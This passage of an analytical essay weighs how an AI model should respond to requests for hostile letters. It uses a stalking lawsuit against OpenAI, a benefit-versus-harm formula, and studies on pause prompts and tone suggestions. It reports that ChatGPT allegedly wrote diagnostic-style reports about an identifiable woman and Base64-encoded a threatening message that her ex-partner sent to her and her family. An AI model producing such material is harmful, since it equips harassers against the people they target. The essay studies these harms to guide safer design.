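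Doe told OpenAI in writing on 13 November 2025 that the man had sent the reports to people she knew. That was five months before she sued, so she didn't invent the claim for the lawsuit. Her message mentioned a score of "31.2 out of 120", which is exactly 26 per cent and matches the report her lawyers describe. Edelson PC also quotes an email in which the man sent OpenAI a link to this report and called it "AI scientific research". If the email is genuine, there is little doubt that the report exists and that ChatGPT wrote it.

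The evidence that he sent it to her family and managers is weaker. Doe's allegation is specific and plausible, and the recipients could easily confirm it, but so far the only evidence is her own statement. News articles such as IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* repeat her account without independently verifying it. OpenAI responded that it was reviewing the filing and had suspended the relevant accounts.

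What ChatGPT told the man in private is less certain, because Doe had not seen his chat logs when she sued. Her lawyers relied on the reports, his emails and his own descriptions. They also say that when an OpenAI employee restored his account in August 2025, it contained conversations called "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But their evidence for these titles is a screenshot he sent Doe almost four weeks later, so it can't show what the employee saw.

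One of the titles, "Fetal suffocation calculation", may also be less sinister than it sounds. In *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2026) suggests that it probably refers to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women deprives fetuses of oxygen. The complaint lists a file of his called "Fetal Asphyxiation from Maternal Sleep Apnea", which supports this reading. A reviewer who judged the title by its wording would have misread it.

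The same reviewer might have approved the psychological reports, which use clinical language and contain no slurs or threats in the passages that Doe's lawyers quote. The reports' form is a better clue to whether they had an audience. A scoring table with a citation style is more useful for convincing other people than for getting over a breakup. The user may also have wanted to convince himself, so the form makes an audience likely but doesn't prove there was one.

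A later request was a clearer sign that the man meant his words for someone else, because people rarely need to encode a message that only they will read. On 31 December, Doe alleges, he used ChatGPT to convert a message into Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and numbers. The message said that she had disappeared and that he had "no evidence she was alive today". He sent the code to her and her relatives and told them to have an AI decode it.

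Police arrested the man in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, but later ordered his release because the state took too long to move him to a psychiatric facility. In the April hearing, Judge Kahn also required OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until 6 May. Volokh objects that the man had no chance to argue for his own free-speech rights, and asks whether a court could cut off someone's Gmail in the same way. Volokh sees no such problem if OpenAI itself chooses to suspend an account.

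Bloomberg Government reports that Doe also wants the court to stop ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people. Such a rule would restrict a form of text regardless of who was going to read it. Private users would lose something, since the dispatcher might find an assessment of Colin's personality interesting. But an assistant that has never met Colin can't diagnose him, so she would lose very little of value, and the same document could do him a lot of damage if she sent it to his employer.

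### A rule for deciding

That comparison between what private users lose and what targets suffer can be made more exact. Return to the exercise in Anthropic's constitution, and imagine everyone who sends an assistant much the same request for a hostile letter. Four quantities matter:

- s is the share of these people who will send the letter.
- b is the benefit to each person who keeps it private.
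- h is the harm to the target each time someone sends it.
- c is the share of that harm that the assistant adds, beyond what the sender would have done without it.

If the assistant writes the letter, the people who keep it private gain b(1 − s) on average across the whole group. The people who send it cause extra harm of s × c × h. Writing the letter does more good than harm when

b(1 − s) > sch.

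Adding bs to both sides gives b > s(b + ch), and dividing by the bracket gives

s < b/(b + ch).

Suppose b is 1, h is 20 and c is 0.3, so that the target suffers twenty times as much as a private user gains, and the assistant is responsible for three-tenths of that harm. The limit is 1/(1 + 6), or about 14 per cent. If 100 out of 1,000 people send the letter, the other 900 gain 900 units and the targets suffer 600 extra units of harm, so the assistant should write it. If 200 people send it, the benefit is 800 and the extra harm is 1,200, so the assistant should not.

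If the senders could not have hurt their targets without the assistant, c is 1 and the limit falls to about 5 per cent. The table shows how the limit changes with the kind of help. All the values are invented.

| Kind of help | b | h | c | Largest acceptable share of senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening to a letter the user has already written | 1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Making the user's letter harsher | 1 | 20 | 0.3 | 14% |
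| Writing a letter the user could not have written | 1 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Making a letter harsher when senders would post it publicly | 1 | 200 | 0.3 | 1.6% |

The first row shows why an assistant can listen to almost anything without worrying about where the user's words will go. If listening adds nothing to the harm, the assistant has no reason to stop, even if every user in the group will send the words. Doe's case, if her account is accurate, belongs near the third row. She told OpenAI that her ex could not have humiliated her in this way without ChatGPT, and her lawyers stress how many official-looking documents it let him produce.

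The result depends heavily on b, which should count only the benefit the hostile letter adds over the best alternative. If the dispatcher would feel just as much better after a sympathetic conversation with no new insults in it, b and the limit are both 0, and a single sender among a million users would be enough to make writing the letter a mistake. If the letter leaves her angrier, b is negative and writing it does harm even if nobody sends it. The experiments on venting give some reason to fear this, although they hardly tested writing. Even if b is 0.1, with the other values as in the second row, the limit is only 1.6 per cent.

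### What the rule leaves out

Sending a letter can do good, which the rule doesn't count. A blunt email might make Colin admit his mistake, or at least stop him from doing the same thing to someone else. If that benefit is larger than the harm the assistant adds, the assistant should help, no matter how many of the people who ask plan to send the letter. The benefit of a firm complaint is often large enough to justify helping, though this is seldom true of any insults it contains.

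The rule also treats s as fixed, but the assistant's response can change it. A user may be more likely to send a polished letter than a rough one. If an assistant becomes known for writing cruel letters, people who want to send them will choose it, so the share of senders among its users will rise.

Adding benefits and harms together hides who gets which. Nine hundred people can feel slightly better while a hundred targets are harmed without having agreed to it. Someone who thinks Colin has a right not to suffer for other people's relief would want a lower limit than the formula gives. The average harm may also hide a few disasters, such as a letter that reaches someone who is already suicidal.

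The rule does not account for violence. Under it, a man who keeps his letter in a drawer and attacks his manager a week later counts as a private user who benefited. The rule is also based only on consequences, so it does not address the view that a slur is wrong even if nobody receives it.

The greatest practical difficulty is that nobody knows s, because researchers have yet to measure how many people send the hostile letters that assistants write for them. A company could get a rough estimate by asking a sample of users a day later what they did with the text, though some would lie. It could get a better one from agents' records of what they sent. Because benefit and harm both change in proportion to s, the assistant needs only its best estimate. But if that estimate could reasonably be anything from 2 to 40 per cent, the formula only shows what people disagree about.

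### Refusing, complying and writing for the drawer

If the dispatcher is lying about keeping the letter private, an assistant that refuses adds no harm. But she can still write the letter herself or ask another model, so Colin isn't necessarily any safer. If she is telling the truth, she loses some help for no reason. She also learns to give a better excuse next time, such as that the letter is for a play.

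Complying has the opposite weakness, because it gives a liar the same help as an honest user. The damage is limited only by how little the assistant added.

The assistant could also write something that is useful in private but ill-suited to sending. If the dispatcher says she just needs to get it out, the assistant might offer this: "I lost a promotion I had worked for, over a mistake I believe was Colin's. When he smiled in that meeting, I felt as if I had disappeared. I keep thinking of what I should have said." The text is about her, not about how contemptible he is. It is also closer to the writing that researchers have found helpful, and if she emails it to Colin after all, it will hurt him much less than a letter that calls him a coward.

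A user who was lying and wanted to wound Colin would have to rewrite the text. The assistant still has to choose the form with some care, because changing "you are a liar" to "Colin is a liar" makes a text less suitable as a letter to him but more suitable as a public post. The reports about Doe were also in the third person. The text is safe because it contains no verdict on Colin's character and no details that would help anyone find him.

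The dispatcher may find this draft unsatisfying, because she asked for fury. To choose between forms, the assistant can ask what she wants the letter for. OpenAI's 2025 rule against asking about intent didn't seem to prohibit asking for this purpose. If she says she wants to feel she has answered him back, the assistant might write the scene as a conversation in which she does most of the talking.

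### A pause before sending

A fourth response is to write the letter but ask the user to reconsider before sending it. The best evidence for this comes from *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021), which reports an experiment in early 2021 on about 219,000 Twitter users who were about to post an offensive reply. Twitter showed a random half of them their reply again and asked whether they wanted to review it. They could post it unchanged, edit it or delete it.

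People posted 69 per cent of these replies unchanged, edited 22 per cent and cancelled 9 per cent. Katsaros and colleagues examined 100 of the edits and found that 37 made the reply less offensive, 60 left it about as offensive as before, and three made it worse. In those 60, the writer had often only put asterisks in a swear word. Altogether, the prompt led people to cancel or soften about 17 per cent of their offensive replies.

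Over the six weeks, users who got the prompt posted 6.4 per cent fewer offensive replies than those who didn't, with no clear change in how many replies they posted overall. They also became slightly less likely to write another offensive reply later. The study is unusually good evidence because it was an experiment on people who were about to post, though all three researchers worked for Twitter at the time and the company paid for it.

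People cancelled 11 per cent of their replies the first time they saw the prompt, and a smaller share each time after that. If an assistant ends every angry conversation with "You may want to sleep on this", the dispatcher will probably stop reading it. The researchers had also expected people to delete fewer tweets afterwards, because they would regret fewer. This didn't happen, so the study shows that a pause reduces offensive posts but not that it reduces regret.

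Twitter controlled the button that sent the reply, as most assistants do not, so it could interrupt people only when they were about to post. A chatbot has to give its warning when it writes the letter, which may be hours before the dispatcher decides to send it. An agent or an email program can ask just before sending.

A pause doesn't require the assistant to work out who is lying. It can stop a person who lied on impulse, but a determined liar will click through it.

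### Suggesting a different tone

An assistant can also suggest changing the message. *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone* (Hagedorn and Klinger, 2026) reports three experiments on such suggestions. In the first two, 1,532 people in Britain wrote a one-sentence message to a shop in an imagined negotiation over a bicycle repair. A writing assistant then recommended making it sound either friendlier, to give a good impression, or more assertive, to get a better offer. Some participants received a recommendation that an AI had chosen after classifying their message's tone, and the others received one at random.

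About 57 per cent of people chose to change their message after an AI-based recommendation, compared with about 38 per cent after a random one. They were as willing to make a message harsher as kinder. In the second experiment, 53 per cent accepted a recommendation to be assertive, while 45 per cent accepted one to be friendly.

In the third experiment, 408 other people read the messages as if they ran the shop. The friendlier revisions raised their average rating of how much they would enjoy working with the customer again from about 3.8 to 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 9. The assertive revisions made them less willing to make concessions. Average ratings of that willingness fell from about 5.2 for the original messages to 4.7 when the AI had chosen the recommendation, and to 4.2 when the recommendation was random. The assistant had told the writers that sounding assertive would improve their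 chances of a good offer, and many had followed this bad advice.

Hagedorn and Klinger collected their data in 2023 with a simple purpose-built classifier that only recommended a tone, whereas a modern chatbot would rewrite the message. The participants also had no real grievance. A person haggling over an imaginary bicycle has no reason to want the shopkeeper to suffer, but a dispatcher who wants to hurt Colin might reject every gentle suggestion. Still, the experiments show that an assistant's advice can shift a message's tone in either direction and that the recipient notices. An assistant that offers, unasked, to make a letter "more powerful" could therefore add to the harm when the user would have settled for a milder one.

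Suggesting a friendlier version works fairly well when the user is lying, because the suggestion does no harm wherever the text ends up. She can ignore it, but the assistant hasn't given her anything to use against Colin.

### Comparing the responses

The decision rule can compare these options if each one gets a number. Suppose again that 1,000 people ask for a hostile letter, that 200 of them will send it, and that b is 1, h is 20 and c is 0.3. Assume generously that a pause would stop 17 per cent of the senders, the share of Twitter replies that people cancelled or softened. Assume also that the private version keeps four-fifths of the benefit and that, if someone sends that version, the assistant adds a twentieth of the harm.

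| Response | Benefit to private users | Harm added to targets | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write the hostile letter | 800 | 1,200 | −400 |
| Write the hostile letter and add a pause | 834 | 996 | −162 |
| Write a version meant for private use | 640 | 200 | +440 |

The 200 senders include everyone who lied, so the table already accounts for dishonesty. A pause reduces the damage but doesn't make up for writing the hostile letter. It would change the decision only if the share of senders started slightly above the limit. For example, a pause would lower a share of 16 per cent to about 13.

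The private version comes out best, but only because of what the table assumes about it. It would still be better than refusing if it kept just over a quarter of the benefit. If people hated it and got nothing from it, refusing would be better. Researchers could test those assumptions by giving angry people one version or the other and measuring how they felt, and what they sent, over the following week.

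None of these responses deals well with someone who keeps coming back. A man who tells the same lie every night for months can collect a lot of material, even from an assistant that adds only a little each time. The target is best placed to expose him, because the target knows what has arrived. Doe sent OpenAI her ex's name and email address and described what he was sending. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she says it never followed up. If a report like hers checks out, the assistant no longer needs to estimate how likely the user is to send what he asks for. It should then stop writing about her for him, whatever purpose he gives.
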